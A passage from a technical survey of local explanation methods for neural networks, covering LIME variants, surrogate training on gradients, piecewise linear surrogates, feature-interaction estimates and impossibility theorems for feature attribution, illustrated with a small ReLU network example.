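| Compas criminal records, network with a sigmoid layer | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Diabetes records, random forest | 0.62 | 0.58 |
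| Compas criminal records, random forest | 0.30 | 0.30 |

These scores make s-LIME look somewhat better than it is, because Gaudel and colleagues compute R² over the samples each method generates, and a smooth function is easier to fit when segments are slightly faded than when they are removed entirely. A fairer test used predictors whose important features are known. For logistic regression, s-LIME found all the features the model used in both tabular datasets, while LIME found 88% of them for diabetes and 52% for Compas.

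A random forest's output is constant on each of many boxes and jumps between them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and a narrow s-LIME explanation is a list of zeros. Gaudel and colleagues call such an explanation mathematically consistent but useless, and recommend a wider neighbourhood or a surrogate made of rules. The average-gradient identity also fails for forests. SmoothGrad would return zero at every width, while a wide least-squares fit is affected by the jumps and returns a nonzero slope. Agarwal and colleagues require only that the derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite average. A forest meets these conditions, but the integration by parts also needs a continuous output.

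### Choosing the neighbourhood from the data

No single width suits every input. Gaudel and colleagues fitted surrogates to a residual network that classified light curves of stars, and the R² peaked at a width of 0.0001 for one curve, 0.003 for another and 0.02 for a third. Porcari, Breschi and Formentin, in *AutoLIME and PWA-LIME*, choose LIME's kernel width with an outer optimisation and fit the surrogate with an inner one. Others have changed the shape or position of the neighbourhood.

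Laugel and colleagues move the centre of the neighbourhood away from the input. They trained a random forest on two interlocking crescents of points and plotted the class borders implied by LIME's explanations of three inputs. All three borders had similar slopes, although the forest's own border ran in different directions near each input. LIME's explanations reflected the overall trend of the data. Their method searches in growing spheres around the input until it finds a point of the other class, then samples around that point and fits a linear classifier there. They scored each surrogate on how well it reproduced the predictor's classes near the explained input, with 1 as a perfect score. On a credit dataset, the new method scored 0.85, compared with 0.67 for LIME and 0.70 for LIME with a tuned width. On the crescents, it scored 0.97, only slightly above the 0.96 for LIME with a tuned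 width.

The surrogate then describes the nearest class border, which may lie in a different linear region from the input. In the example network, with classes A and B as before, the class B point closest to (2, 3) is near (1.46, 0.31), on the border x1 + 5·x2 = 3. The surrogate's coefficients would have the direction (1, 5), while the gradient at (2, 3) is (3, 3). This surrogate is reasonable for someone who wants to know how to change the class, but it doesn't measure local sensitivity.

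MASALA, by Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, replaces the width with a search for stretches of the data where the predictor looks linear. It works through the features one at a time:

1. Plot the predictions for the training data against the feature.
2. Estimate the slope around each point by a small local regression.
3. Group points with similar slopes, feature values and data density, merging groups that are too sparse or too narrow.

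To explain an input, MASALA selects the training points that share its group in every feature and fits a linear regression to the network's predictions for them. It uses no random sampling, so repeated explanations of an input are identical. The groups resemble the network's linear regions but are not the same, because a plot of predictions against one feature mixes points that differ in all the others, and its bends need not match any boundary of the network.

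Anwar and colleagues tested MASALA on gradient-boosted trees that predict the remaining life of jet engines and on a recurrent network that predicts the temperature at Heathrow Airport. They mainly measured the absolute difference between the outputs of the surrogate and the predictor at the explained input. On the engines, MASALA's average error was 35.9, compared with 66.9 for the best setting of LIME and 60.5 for the best setting of CHILLI, a variant of LIME that samples according to the training data. On the temperatures, MASALA's error was 0.50, and LIME's was 0.00 at a width of 0.1 and 4.66 at a width of 1.

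This measure depends on only one value, so a surrogate that passes through the prediction scores perfectly whatever its coefficients are. LIME scored perfectly on the temperatures, but its consistency over repeated explanations was only 0.54, where 1 means identical, so its coefficients varied considerably from run to run.

*Regional Explanations* proposes a related method, R-LOCO, which divides the input space into regions where features have similar importance and explains an input using the region it falls in. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes more generally that locality is a modelling assumption about which altered inputs should count as nearby, and that geometry alone cannot determine this.

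### Surrogates that bend

Another response to a poor linear fit is to use a piecewise linear surrogate. PL-LIME, from *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* (ICML 2026), gives each feature a piecewise linear function anchored at the explained input. It then multiplies each feature's estimated effect by a nonnegative factor, which is zero for all but a few features. Both stages optimise the same objective, whereas LIME selects features by a separate procedure that may not optimise the objective of the final fit. The paper reports higher fidelity and stability than LIME on synthetic and real tabular data.

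A surrogate that adds up a separate function of each feature can match the example network around (1, 1), on the border of h2, when only one feature changes. The function of x1 can bend there, with a slope of 1 upwards and 3 downwards, and the function of x2 can have a slope of 3 upwards and 5 downwards. But the surrogate fails when the features move together. If both rise by 0.1, it predicts an increase of 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, while the network's output rises by 0.6. The border of h2 runs diagonally, and bends in single features can only represent borders at right angles to an axis, which are rare in trained networks.

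*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2026) also relaxes the assumption of linearity, and drops the assumption that features act independently. Its surrogate is a regression spline, fitted to samples from a ball around the input, with the positions of the bends chosen during fitting. The surrogate's root mean square error was on average 32% lower than that of the local explanation methods it was compared with. A more flexible surrogate almost always fits better, so this reduction in error has to be weighed against the longer explanation that the user must read.

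### What smoothing removes

SmoothGrad returns the exact gradient of the average of f under Gaussian noise. In the example network, this averaging has the same effect as replacing each ReLU with a rounded version whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 1 around the border. The explanation (1.15, 4.84) is exact for this rounded network but only approximate for the real one.

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a general problem of methods that smooth a saliency map after training. The paper measures a map's complexity by its expected frequency, which is the sum of each spatial frequency multiplied by its power. Grainy maps score higher because they contain strong high frequencies. The paper measures unfaithfulness by the explanation gap, which is the difference in expected frequency between the explanations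 of the original network and those of its smooth surrogate.

They argue that the graininess comes from the network itself and is not noise, because sharp transitions in a ReLU network produce high frequencies in its gradient. To test this, they used a ReLU smoothed by a Gaussian as the activation and trained networks that differed only in how sharp its corner was. They used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet at two resolutions, with ten random starts for each. In all four settings, the expected frequency of the plain gradient rose on average as the corner became sharper.

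A developer who wants cleaner maps can therefore train a smoother network and explain it by its own gradient, without a surrogate, but this does not help someone who has to explain an existing ReLU network. The explanation gap is also a limited test of faithfulness. A large gap shows that smoothing removed detail, but the gap can be small even when the two maps highlight different pixels, because different maps can have the same mix of frequencies.

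### Training a predictor that its surrogate can fit

Instead of improving the surrogate, one can train the predictor to be easy to imitate. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Transparency for Structured Data*, three of whom also developed ROLL, set this up as a co-operative game. One player is the predictor f, which can be any neural network. The others are witnesses, simple models such as linear functions or small decision trees, one for the neighbourhood B_i of each training example x_i. Each witness fits the predictor as well as it can in its neighbourhood, and the predictor learns to predict the labels while staying close to the witnesses. The training objective is to minimise the sum over all examples of

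loss(f(x_i), y_i) + λ · [minimum over witnesses g of the average of d(f(x_j), g(x_j)) over x_j in B_i]

where d measures disagreement and λ sets how much it counts. The predictor can still be complicated overall, because each witness has to match it only locally.

The neighbourhood must contain enough points for the penalty to have any effect. A linear witness with d coefficients and no constant can match any d outputs at points in general position, so it needs at least d + 1 points. With a constant term it needs at least d + 2, which is also the number of equations OpenAPI uses to check its answer. A decision tree of depth k needs at least 2^k + 1 points.

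Lee and colleagues also propose a version that needs less computation, in which the predictor is penalised only for its disagreement with the witness at x_i. If this penalty and the loss against the label are both squared errors, and the predictor is flexible enough, its output at x_i settles at (y_i + λ·g(x_i)) / (1 + λ), a weighted average of the label and the witness's value. A stricter version sets a hard limit on the disagreement in every neighbourhood.

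The first test of the approach used Tox21, a dataset of 7,831 molecules with 12 toxicity labels. The predictor was a network that takes a molecule's graph as input, and the witnesses were decision trees that check for chemical substructures. The performance column gives the AUC, the probability that the predictor ranks a toxic molecule above a harmless one. The agreement columns give the share of pairs that the witness ranks in the same order as the predictor.

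| Training | AUC | Agreement within neighbourhoods | Agreement across the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.815 | 0.735 | 0.922 |
| Penalty on disagreement | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.967 |
| Hard limit on disagreement | 0.744 | 0.764 | 0.959 |

The penalty improved agreement without reducing accuracy, while the hard limit greatly reduced accuracy and added little agreement. The penalty's gain within neighbourhoods is modest. The result across the test set is more impressive, because trees three levels shallower agreed with the penalised predictor (0.958) better than full-depth trees agreed with the ordinary one.

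In the second test, a recurrent network forecast the vibration of machine bearings, and each witness was a linear formula that predicts the next reading from the previous two. A weak penalty reduced the forecasting error from 0.0814 to 0.0806. A much stronger one reduced the network's disagreement with the witnesses by 73% and the change in the witnesses' coefficients from one moment to the next by 84%, but increased the forecasting error by 14%.

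ExpO, a penalty from 2020, applies the same idea to linear surrogates of ordinary tabular predictors. During training it samples points around an example, fits a linear model to the network's outputs there and adds the average squared error of that fit to the loss. The networks had leaky ReLU activations, so they were piecewise linear. On records of seriously ill hospital patients, ExpO reduced the average squared error of LIME's explanations over a neighbourhood from 0.182 to 0.051 for the positive class, while accuracy stayed at about 83%. For MAPLE, which fits a linear model to training points that a tree ensemble groups with the input, the error fell from 0.035 to 0.018. Standard penalties on large weights reduced these errors almost not at all.

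The penalty's effect on accuracy depends on its strength. On a breast cancer dataset, a network with a moderate ExpO penalty was 99% accurate, and LIME's error over the neighbourhood was 0.1. Increasing the penalty reduced the error to 0.0035 and the accuracy to 92%. In another test, people had to change the features of a house until the predicted price reached a target, guided only by the explanations. Both they and a simple program that followed the coefficients needed fewer steps with the ExpO-trained network than with an ordinary one.

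ROLL is designed to keep the gradient constant around each training example. ExpO penalises only the part of the output that a linear model cannot fit, so a network trained with it can still have a steep slope or small ripples around a straight line. These ripples barely affect a surrogate fitted to the network's outputs, but they can turn the gradient at a single input in almost any direction.

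## Training surrogates on the gradients themselves

A surrogate fitted only to outputs can have small ripples of its own, which change its gradient much more than its output. Suppose a surrogate of the example network computes f(x1, x2) + 0.01·sin(1000·x1). Its output never differs from the network's by more than 0.01, and at (2, 1) it returns 4.009 instead of 4. But the slope of the added term ranges from −10 to 10, and at (2, 1) the surrogate's coefficient for x1 is −2.7 instead of 1.

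Matching gradients gives a stronger guarantee than matching outputs. If two continuous piecewise linear functions have the same gradient throughout a connected area, they can differ only by a constant, and a single known output determines that constant. The target gradients can come from backpropagation or, if the weights are unavailable, from queries to the network.

### Values and gradients together

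Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, train a surrogate on outputs and gradients at once. The name comes from Sobolev spaces, where the distance between two functions depends on their derivatives as well as their values. For a surrogate m, the basic version minimises the average over the training inputs of

(f(x) − m(x))² + ‖∇f(x) − ∇m(x)‖²

where ∇ denotes the input gradient. Take x1 + 4·x2 − 2 as the surrogate, the wrong formula that fits the example network's outputs at (2, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 3). The value term is zero at all three inputs. The surrogate's gradient is (1, 4), while the network's is (1, 5) at (2, 1) and (3, 1), and (3, 3) at (2, 3). The gradient term is therefore 1, 1 and 5, which exposes the error.

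A network with many outputs has a gradient for each of them, and computing them all at every training step is slow. Czarnecki and colleagues instead combine the outputs into one number with random weights, train the surrogate to match the gradient of that number, and draw new weights at each step.

Training on gradients can also reduce the number of inputs needed. One output and one gradient give d + 1 numbers, which matches the number of unknowns in the local linear model, so one input can replace d + 1 output queries. Czarnecki and colleagues offer this only as an intuition, because the regions of a real network share weights and their borders move during training.

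They tested the method on seven standard optimisation test functions, using ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and between 20 and 10,000 training points. Adding gradients greatly reduced the error on new points for six of the seven functions. The exception was Ackley's function, which has many small, steep bumps. With few training points, a surrogate that copies the slope of one bump extends it to places where the slope is different. With enough points, Sobolev training did better on this function too. Image classifiers may resemble Ackley's function more than the other six, since their gradients can change over distances far smaller than those between training images.

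Czarnecki and colleagues also compressed networks that play Atari games into smaller ones. Matching gradients made the small networks imitate the originals more closely on new episodes, though only slightly for Pong. These results compare outputs, so they show that gradients help a surrogate learn the original's outputs, but not how accurate the surrogate's own gradients are on new inputs.

Srinivas and Fleuret use a similar objective in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018), where the Jacobian is the matrix that lists the gradients of all the outputs. They relate it to training on noisy inputs. Let e be the difference between the outputs of the network and the surrogate at some input, and g the difference between their gradients. If both are linear over the range of the noise, adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input makes the average squared difference

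e² + σ²·‖g‖²

Fitting outputs at noisy inputs therefore also matches gradients, but only with a weight of σ². With σ = 0.01, an error in the gradient counts one ten-thousandth as much as an equal error in the output. Adding a gradient term to the loss lets the user choose this weight independently of the noise.

### Whether the fit is reachable

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that, for any outputs and gradients specified at a finite set of inputs, there is a ReLU network that matches them. *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) proves that training can find such a fit for very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on values and on slopes in chosen directions, if the inputs are sufficiently far apart. A training loss of zero is therefore no evidence that the gradient is right between the training inputs. Checking this requires comparing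 gradients on inputs held back from training.

ReLU surrogates can be slow to learn gradients. *Sobolev Training for Implicit Neural Representations with Approximated Image Derivatives* (2022), which trains networks to represent images as continuous functions, notes that ReLU networks converge relatively poorly under Sobolev training. The example network suggests one reason. Its gradient at (2, 1) is 3·(1, 1) − 2·(1, −1), which does not include the bias of h1. A small change in that bias moves the border of h1 but leaves the gradient unchanged at almost every input. The gradient term therefore doesn't indicate which way to move the border, and training has to rely on the value term for that.

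### Better gradients from outputs alone

Momeni, Uhlich and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization*, improve a surrogate's gradients without any target gradients. Their loss, GradPIE, compares each training input x with its nearest neighbours x′ in the training data, and averages

|(f(x′) − f(x)) − (m(x′) − m(x))|

The difference between two outputs is the sum of the small changes along the path between the inputs, and the gradient determines each change. When x and x′ are close, the loss is therefore roughly the error in the surrogate's gradient along the step from x to x′. Adding a constant to the surrogate's output does not change the loss.

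Momeni and colleagues developed the method for design problems, in which an optimiser follows the surrogate's gradient towards a better design. They tested it on a simulation of coupled oscillators, where they could compute the exact gradient. They trained the same network on 1,000 examples with GradPIE and with the ordinary absolute error. GradPIE reduced the relative error of the gradient by over 27% with 7 inputs and by over 20% with 10. Using more neighbours did not always help.

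The experiments on an amplifier circuit with 10 variables and an optical system with 3,600 measured only the quality of the resulting design. With GradPIE, the optimiser needed about 60% fewer queries to match what the ordinary surrogate achieved in 200 rounds. This is good indirect evidence of better gradients, since the two surrogates differed only in their training loss.

The loss doesn't capture errors on scales smaller than the spacing between data points. The ripple described above changes the difference between two outputs by at most 0.02. If neighbours are 0.1 apart, the slope between them is therefore wrong by at most 0.2, even though the surrogate's gradient at a single point can be wrong by 10. This makes GradPIE better suited to users who want the average slope between nearby inputs than to those who want the exact gradient at one input.

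### Fitting the gradient as a vector

A surrogate can also predict the gradient directly. It takes an input and returns d numbers, one for each partial derivative, and is trained by ordinary regression with the network's gradients as targets. However, a vector field fitted this way need not be the gradient of any function.

For example, no function has the gradient (x2, 0). If we go from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by raising x1 first and then x2, these slopes predict a total change of 0. If we raise x2 first and then x1, they predict a change of 1. With a surrogate that has this flaw, the predicted combined effect of two changes can depend on their order.

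A smooth vector field (G1, G2) on the whole plane is a gradient exactly when the derivative of G1 with respect to x2 equals the derivative of G2 with respect to x1. The gradient of a piecewise linear network is constant inside each region, so both derivatives are zero there and only the borders add a constraint. Because the network's output is continuous, the jump in the gradient across a border must be perpendicular to that border. On the line x1 = x2, the gradient jumps by (2, −2), which is perpendicular to the line's direction, (1, 1). A regression that learns the right gradients but tilts the border slightly violates this condition.

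Czarnecki and colleagues prove a related limit on Sobolev training. If the target gradients are not the true gradients of the target outputs, no smooth surrogate can match both the outputs and the gradients to arbitrary accuracy throughout a region. This problem may arise when the gradients are estimated from queries.

### The gradient as a decision tree

The target is constant in each region, and linear inequalities define the regions. An oblique decision tree, whose splits can test weighted sums of the features, can therefore represent the target exactly. For the example network, the tree splits on x1 + x2 > 1 and then, in both branches, on x1 > x2. Its four leaves hold the gradients (1, 5), (3, 3), (−2, 2) and (0, 0). An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, so it could only approximate the diagonal borders with a staircase of splits.

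*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses this correspondence in the opposite direction. Oblique trees are hard to train directly because the data can be split in a huge number of ways and hard splits provide no useful gradient. Lee and Jaakkola instead train a ReLU network and build the tree's predictions from the network's gradients.

A locally constant network combines a ReLU network with an output function. The ReLU network has M neurons, one per layer, and each neuron receives all the input features and the outputs of the earlier neurons. The output function takes the gradients and intercepts of these neurons and returns a prediction. The gradients and intercepts are constant within a linear region, so the prediction is too, as in a leaf of a decision tree.

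They prove that locally constant networks and oblique trees can represent exactly the same functions. A network can be converted into a tree one neuron at a time, in order. Each branch fixes the states of the earlier neurons, so the next neuron adds one linear inequality, which becomes the next split. To convert a tree of depth T into a network, a single hidden layer with one neuron for each of the tree's 2^T − 1 splits can record which way every split goes, and the output function can then look up the leaf.

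M neurons are therefore enough for a tree with 2^M leaves, although some leaves may be empty. If the extra neuron max(0, f(x1, x2) − 1) again follows the example network, the tree gains a third level. That neuron is always off in the two wedges where h1 is off, so only six of the eight leaves contain inputs.

The splits of such a tree can't all vary independently, because they share the weights of only M neurons. Two splits at the same depth differ only by multiples of the weights in earlier splits. In the example, the third-level splits where h1 is on have coefficients (1, 5) and (3, 3), which differ by (−2, 2), a multiple of h2's weights. A network with M neurons therefore can't represent every tree of depth M, but this restriction makes overfitting less likely.

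When a neuron is off, its gradient is zero and remains zero after a small change in the weights, so training gets no signal from it. To get around this, Lee and Jaakkola begin with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and gradually replace it with ReLU. Training without this step did not work well on the dataset where they tried it.

They tested the method on five datasets of molecules. For the four classification tasks, the features recorded which of 2,048 chemical substructures each molecule contained.

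| Model | Bace (AUC) | HIV (AUC) | SIDER (AUC) | Tox21 (AUC) | PDBbind (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree (CART) | 0.652 | 0.544 | 0.570 | 0.651 | 1.573 |
| Oblique tree (HHCART) | 0.545 | 0.636 | 0.570 | 0.638 | 1.530 |
| Oblique tree (TAO) | 0.734 | 0.627 | 0.577 | 0.676 | not applicable |
| Locally constant network | 0.839 | 0.728 | 0.624 | 0.781 | 1.508 |
| Random forest | 0.869 | 0.796 | 0.685 | 0.839 | 1.256 |
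| Ensemble of smoothed locally constant networks | 0.874 | 0.757 | 0.685 | 0.822 | 1.219 |

The locally constant network did better than every other single tree on all five datasets, by a wide margin on most. The random forest did better still, and only the ensemble of locally constant networks was competitive with it. Lee and Jaakkola recommend converting the network into a tree to interpret it, but they allowed trees up to 12 levels deep, and each split is a weighted sum that can involve all 2,048 substructures. Understanding one leaf could therefore require reading 12 of these sums.

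The conversion also works for an existing ReLU network, with the network's gradients stored in the leaves. But the tree then has up to one level per hidden neuron, or up to 1,200 levels for the MNIST classifier discussed earlier, so a readable summary requires merging the network's regions.

### Merging regions into a few linear models

Merging regions makes the explanation inexact. If one leaf covered both wedges where h1 is on, the best single gradient would be an average of (1, 5) and (3, 3), such as (2, 4), which is wrong in both. The methods below fit their linear models to outputs or labels rather than gradients, so their coefficients could differ even from the average gradient.

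*Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations* (Ahuja, Zame and van der Schaar, 2018) divides the range of the predictor's outputs into intervals, clusters the inputs within each interval and fits a linear model to each cluster. It finds the intervals that minimise the total error by dynamic programming, which builds the best division from the best divisions of smaller parts of the data. However, inputs with similar outputs can have different gradients. The example network returns 4 at both (2, 1) and (1, 4/3), where the gradients are (1, 5) and (3, 3).

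GLEAMS (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) divides the input space into rectangular cells. It queries the predictor at points spread evenly over the whole space and fits a linear model to the outputs. If the fit is poor, it splits the space along the feature where the errors show the clearest break, then repeats the process in each part. It stops splitting a cell when the linear model's R² exceeds 0.95 or the cell has too few points to split. To explain an input, one looks up its cell and reads the coefficients, without querying the predictor again. The cell's edges also show the range over which the surrogate applies that explanation.

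GLEAMS ranks features over the whole input space by averaging the absolute values of each feature's coefficients across cells, weighted by cell volume. If both features of the example network run from 0 to 1, its four regions have equal areas. If the cells matched these regions exactly, x1 would have an importance of (1 + 3 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1.5 and x2 an importance of (5 + 3 + 2 + 0)/4 = 2.5.

Rectangles cannot follow diagonal borders, though. GLEAMS recovered two artificial piecewise linear functions almost perfectly, but Visani and colleagues had built both from rectangular cells. On real data, they measured how well the size of each coefficient predicted the effect of varying that feature within the cell, using a rank correlation in which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For neural networks with two hidden layers of 264 neurons, the results were:

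| Dataset | GLEAMS | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| House prices | −0.19 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Parkinson's monitoring | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.55 |

Visani and colleagues describe GLEAMS as on a par with established methods, but these figures support that only for the wine dataset. They attribute the poor results on the other two datasets to the larger number of features, and expect more queries to help. They had limited the queries so that each dataset took about five minutes.

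Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, merge regions according to the network's own activation patterns. Their method has three stages:

1. Train a student network with one wide hidden layer to imitate the original network, the teacher.
2. Record which of the student's neurons are on for each training input, and cluster these patterns into K groups.
3. Fit a linear model for each group, and a separate logistic regression that predicts the group from the features, to explain why an input belongs to it.

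The student makes clustering easier because its patterns are shorter than the teacher's and it has fewer regions. Its accuracy also helps to locate where the final surrogate loses precision:

| Dataset | Linear model | REALM | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals (error) | 203.5 | 142.3 | 90.4 | 89.5 |
| California house prices (error) | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.525 | 0.515 |
| Forest cover (AUC) | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.991 | 0.995 |

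The student is nearly as accurate as the teacher on all three datasets, so most of the lost accuracy comes from replacing the student's regions with K linear models. On house prices, the error was still 18% above the teacher's even with 150 groups, and the logistic regression predicted the groups with an AUC of only 0.74. More groups improved accuracy on house prices and forest cover, but on bike rentals the error was lowest with 10 groups and rose with more.

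Cheng and colleagues fit the linear models mainly to the true labels. Each group's coefficients therefore describe how the label varies with the features in that part of the data. The scores above do not show whether these coefficients resemble the teacher's gradients. For images, the coefficients apply to features the student has learned, so they do not give the sensitivity to individual pixels.

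### Interactions between features

A surrogate of the gradient can also describe how features interact, meaning how the slope in one feature changes when another feature changes. The usual measure is the second derivative of the output with respect to both features, which is an entry of the Hessian matrix. The Hessian is zero inside a linear region, even though the features of the example network interact. When x2 rises from 1 to 3 at x1 = 2, the slope in x1 changes from 1 to 3, but the whole change happens at the border of h2.

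In *Second Glance*, Shahid, Rahulamathavan and Dogan (2024) propose using a second network to address the zero Hessian of a ReLU network. They trained two ReLU networks, one on a bank's marketing records and one on census records of income, each with five inputs and three hidden layers of four neurons. For each network, they trained a surrogate to predict the five first derivatives from the inputs, then differentiated the surrogate to estimate the Hessian. The surrogates reached an R² of 0.914 on the bank data and 0.826 on the income data.

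These scores measure the fit to the first derivatives, but the explanation uses the surrogate's slopes, which are second derivatives. The ripple problem therefore recurs, because a surrogate can match the first derivatives closely and still have badly wrong second derivatives. For a piecewise linear output the target is a staircase, and the surrogate's slope depends on how sharply it rounds off each step. Spreading a jump from 1 to 3 over a distance of 0.1 gives a second derivative of about 20, while spreading it over a distance of 1 gives about 2. The surrogate is also a freely fitted vector, so its estimate of how x1 affects the slope in x2 can differ from its estimate of how x2 affects the slope in x1, although the two are equal in a true Hessian.

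To validate the method, Shahid and colleagues compared the signs of their estimates with those of SHAP interaction values. The signs agreed in 45.4% of cases for the bank data and 50.4% for the income data, which is about what random signs would produce, provided at least one of the methods gives positive and negative signs about equally often. Shahid and colleagues argue instead that this agreement confirms the method, because random signs would match half the time with a probability of only about 0.01%, which they calculate as 1 in 2^12.5. But that is roughly the probability of guessing 12 or 13 particular signs all correctly. Tossing a coin for each of the 25 signs in a 5 × 5 matrix would match 12.5 of them on average, and would match more than half of them with a probability of 50%.

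The estimates could still be right despite the low agreement. Shahid and colleagues computed the SHAP values from boosted trees trained on the same data, not from the network, and SHAP interactions measure contributions to the output instead of changes in slope. A more direct test would be to move one feature by a stated amount, recompute the original network's gradient and compare its change with the change the surrogate predicts.

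Their networks also end in a sigmoid, so the Hessian of the output probability is not zero in the first place. Inside a linear region, if g1 and g2 are the logit's derivatives, the second derivative of the probability p with respect to x1 and x2 is

p·(1 − p)·(1 − 2p)·g1·g2

If the example network's output is a logit, this equals −0.085 at (2, 1). The formula gives a nonzero value even for logistic regression, whose logit has no interactions. Some of the interactions that Second Glance reports may therefore come from the curve of the sigmoid rather than from the hidden layers.

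*SmoothHess* (2023), by Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, estimates interactions without a second network. Averaging the Hessian over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does with the gradient, would give zero, because the Hessian is zero at almost every copy. SmoothHess instead takes the Hessian of the averaged output, which is smooth and does have curvature. A version of Stein's lemma expresses this Hessian in terms of gradients alone. For Gaussian noise δ with the same standard deviation σ in every feature, the entry for features i and j is

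average of δ_i · (slope in feature j at x + δ) / σ²

In the example, noise that raises x2 enough relative to x1 moves the input to the other side of the border of h2, where the slope in x1 is 3 instead of 1. Positive noise in x2 therefore tends to coincide with a larger slope in x1, so the average is positive. At (2, 1), the interaction between x1 and x2 is practically 0 for σ = 0.1, 0.45 for σ = 0.5 and 0.75 for σ = 1.

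SmoothHess and Second Glance both spread the jump at a border over some distance. In SmoothHess the user sets that distance through σ and can report it with the result, whereas in Second Glance it depends on how smooth the trained surrogate turns out to be.

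## What a local gradient does and does not say about a prediction

Most objections to gradient explanations come from readers who want something other than local sensitivity, such as the effect of a large change to the input or a fact about the data.

### Flat regions

At (0, 0.5), both neurons of the example network are off, so the output is 0 and the gradient is (0, 0). Yet raising x1 by 1 moves the output to 0.5, and raising x2 by 1 moves it to 1.5. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that the output is flat around the input although it depends on the features a little further away.

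The gradient is still correct inside the region. The borders of h1 and h2 are both 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35 away, and no shorter change to the input affects the output. The gradient gives no information beyond that distance, so "x1 has no effect" is a misreading without the qualifier "within 0.35".

Lemhadri, Li and Hastie (2022) note in *RbX* that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients in 2017 with this problem in mind. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises until x = 1 and then stays at 1. Its gradient at x = 2 is zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope over that interval, 0.5, by the change in x, 2, which gives x a contribution of 1, the whole output.

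Integrated gradients can assign nonzero values to the features only if the path from the reference input leaves the flat region. The path from the reference (0, 0) to (0, 0.5) stays inside that region, so integrated gradients assigns zero to both features, as the local gradient does. A linear surrogate fitted over a wide enough neighbourhood would reflect the slopes outside the flat region.

Lemhadri and colleagues start from the output instead. The user states which outputs count as close to the current one, and the explanation gives how far each feature must move for the output to leave that range. At (0, 0.5), if outputs within 0.5 of the current one count as close, x1 must rise by 1, while x2 must rise by 0.67 or fall by 0.75.

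Moving one feature at a time can miss an interaction. For x1·x2 at (0, 0), changing either feature alone never changes the output. RbX therefore approximates the set of close inputs by a flat-sided shape, using gradients estimated at points on the set's edge, and measures each feature's distance to the sides of that shape. With a tolerance of 0.5, both distances are about 1.4. They correctly mark both features as relevant, but they do not predict the effect of changing one feature, since moving x1 alone by 1.4 leaves the product at zero.

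### Contributions and the impossibility theorems

The gradient (1, 5) at (2, 1) does not divide the output of 4 between the two features. Integrated gradients and SHAP give each feature a contribution, and these contributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at a reference. SHAP switches the features from their reference values to their actual values one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders.

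| Reference input | Integrated gradients | SHAP | Total to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 4) | (1.5, 2.5) | 4 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |

The methods give different results for x1 when the reference is (0, 0), and changing the reference reverses the ranking of the features. Neither method is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists five choices that define a contribution: the reference, the value function, the path, the distribution of altered inputs and the rule for what the contributions must add up to. It recommends that researchers report all five.

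The reference can even change by accident. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that give identical predictions for digits, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their gradients are the same, but their integrated gradients maps differ when the reference is all zeros, because zero means black in one network and white in the other. Using a black image as the reference for both removes the difference.

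Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove the more damaging result that contributions may reveal nothing about how the model behaves near the input, even with a fixed reference. The proof covers every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the average output over the reference inputs. Roughly, it is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, the contributions split up in the same way.

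The theorems also assume that the model class includes models that can change their behaviour near the input and compensate elsewhere, as neural networks easily can. The theorems require some reference inputs to lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

Contributions alone cannot show how the output responds to a small change in the input, because two networks can have the same contributions at a point and respond differently. Suppose four more hidden neurons add to the example network's output a function of x1 that is zero up to 1.8, rises to 1 at 1.9, falls to −1 at 2.1 and returns to zero at 2.2. This function is zero at both x1 = 0 and x1 = 2, so with (0, 0) as the reference, it changes none of the contributions at (2, 1). But raising x1 from 2 to 2.1 now lowers the output from 4 to 3.1, whereas in the original network it raises the output to 4.1.

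The same reasoning shows that no rule can reliably infer local behaviour from the contributions. Suppose a rule must decide whether a small rise in x1 raises or lowers the output. Its worst-case success rates for the two kinds of model add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the results extend to practical tasks such as identifying spurious features and finding changes that would reverse a decision.

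Completeness and linearity sound reasonable, but these worst cases prove that they cannot guarantee that contributions won't mislead, though not that contributions do mislead for a typical trained network.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves that the gradient gives correct answers about sensitivity in a small enough neighbourhood, and that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even there. For a piecewise linear network, "small enough" means inside the linear region. In the altered network, the gradient at (2, 1) is (−9, 5), so the output falls as x1 increases slightly, which the contributions do not show. But the gradient wrongly suggests that raising x1 from 2 to 3 would also lower the output, which instead rises from 4 to 5. For questions about such larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then querying the model directly, which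 here takes one extra query at (3, 1).

### Weights that cancel noise

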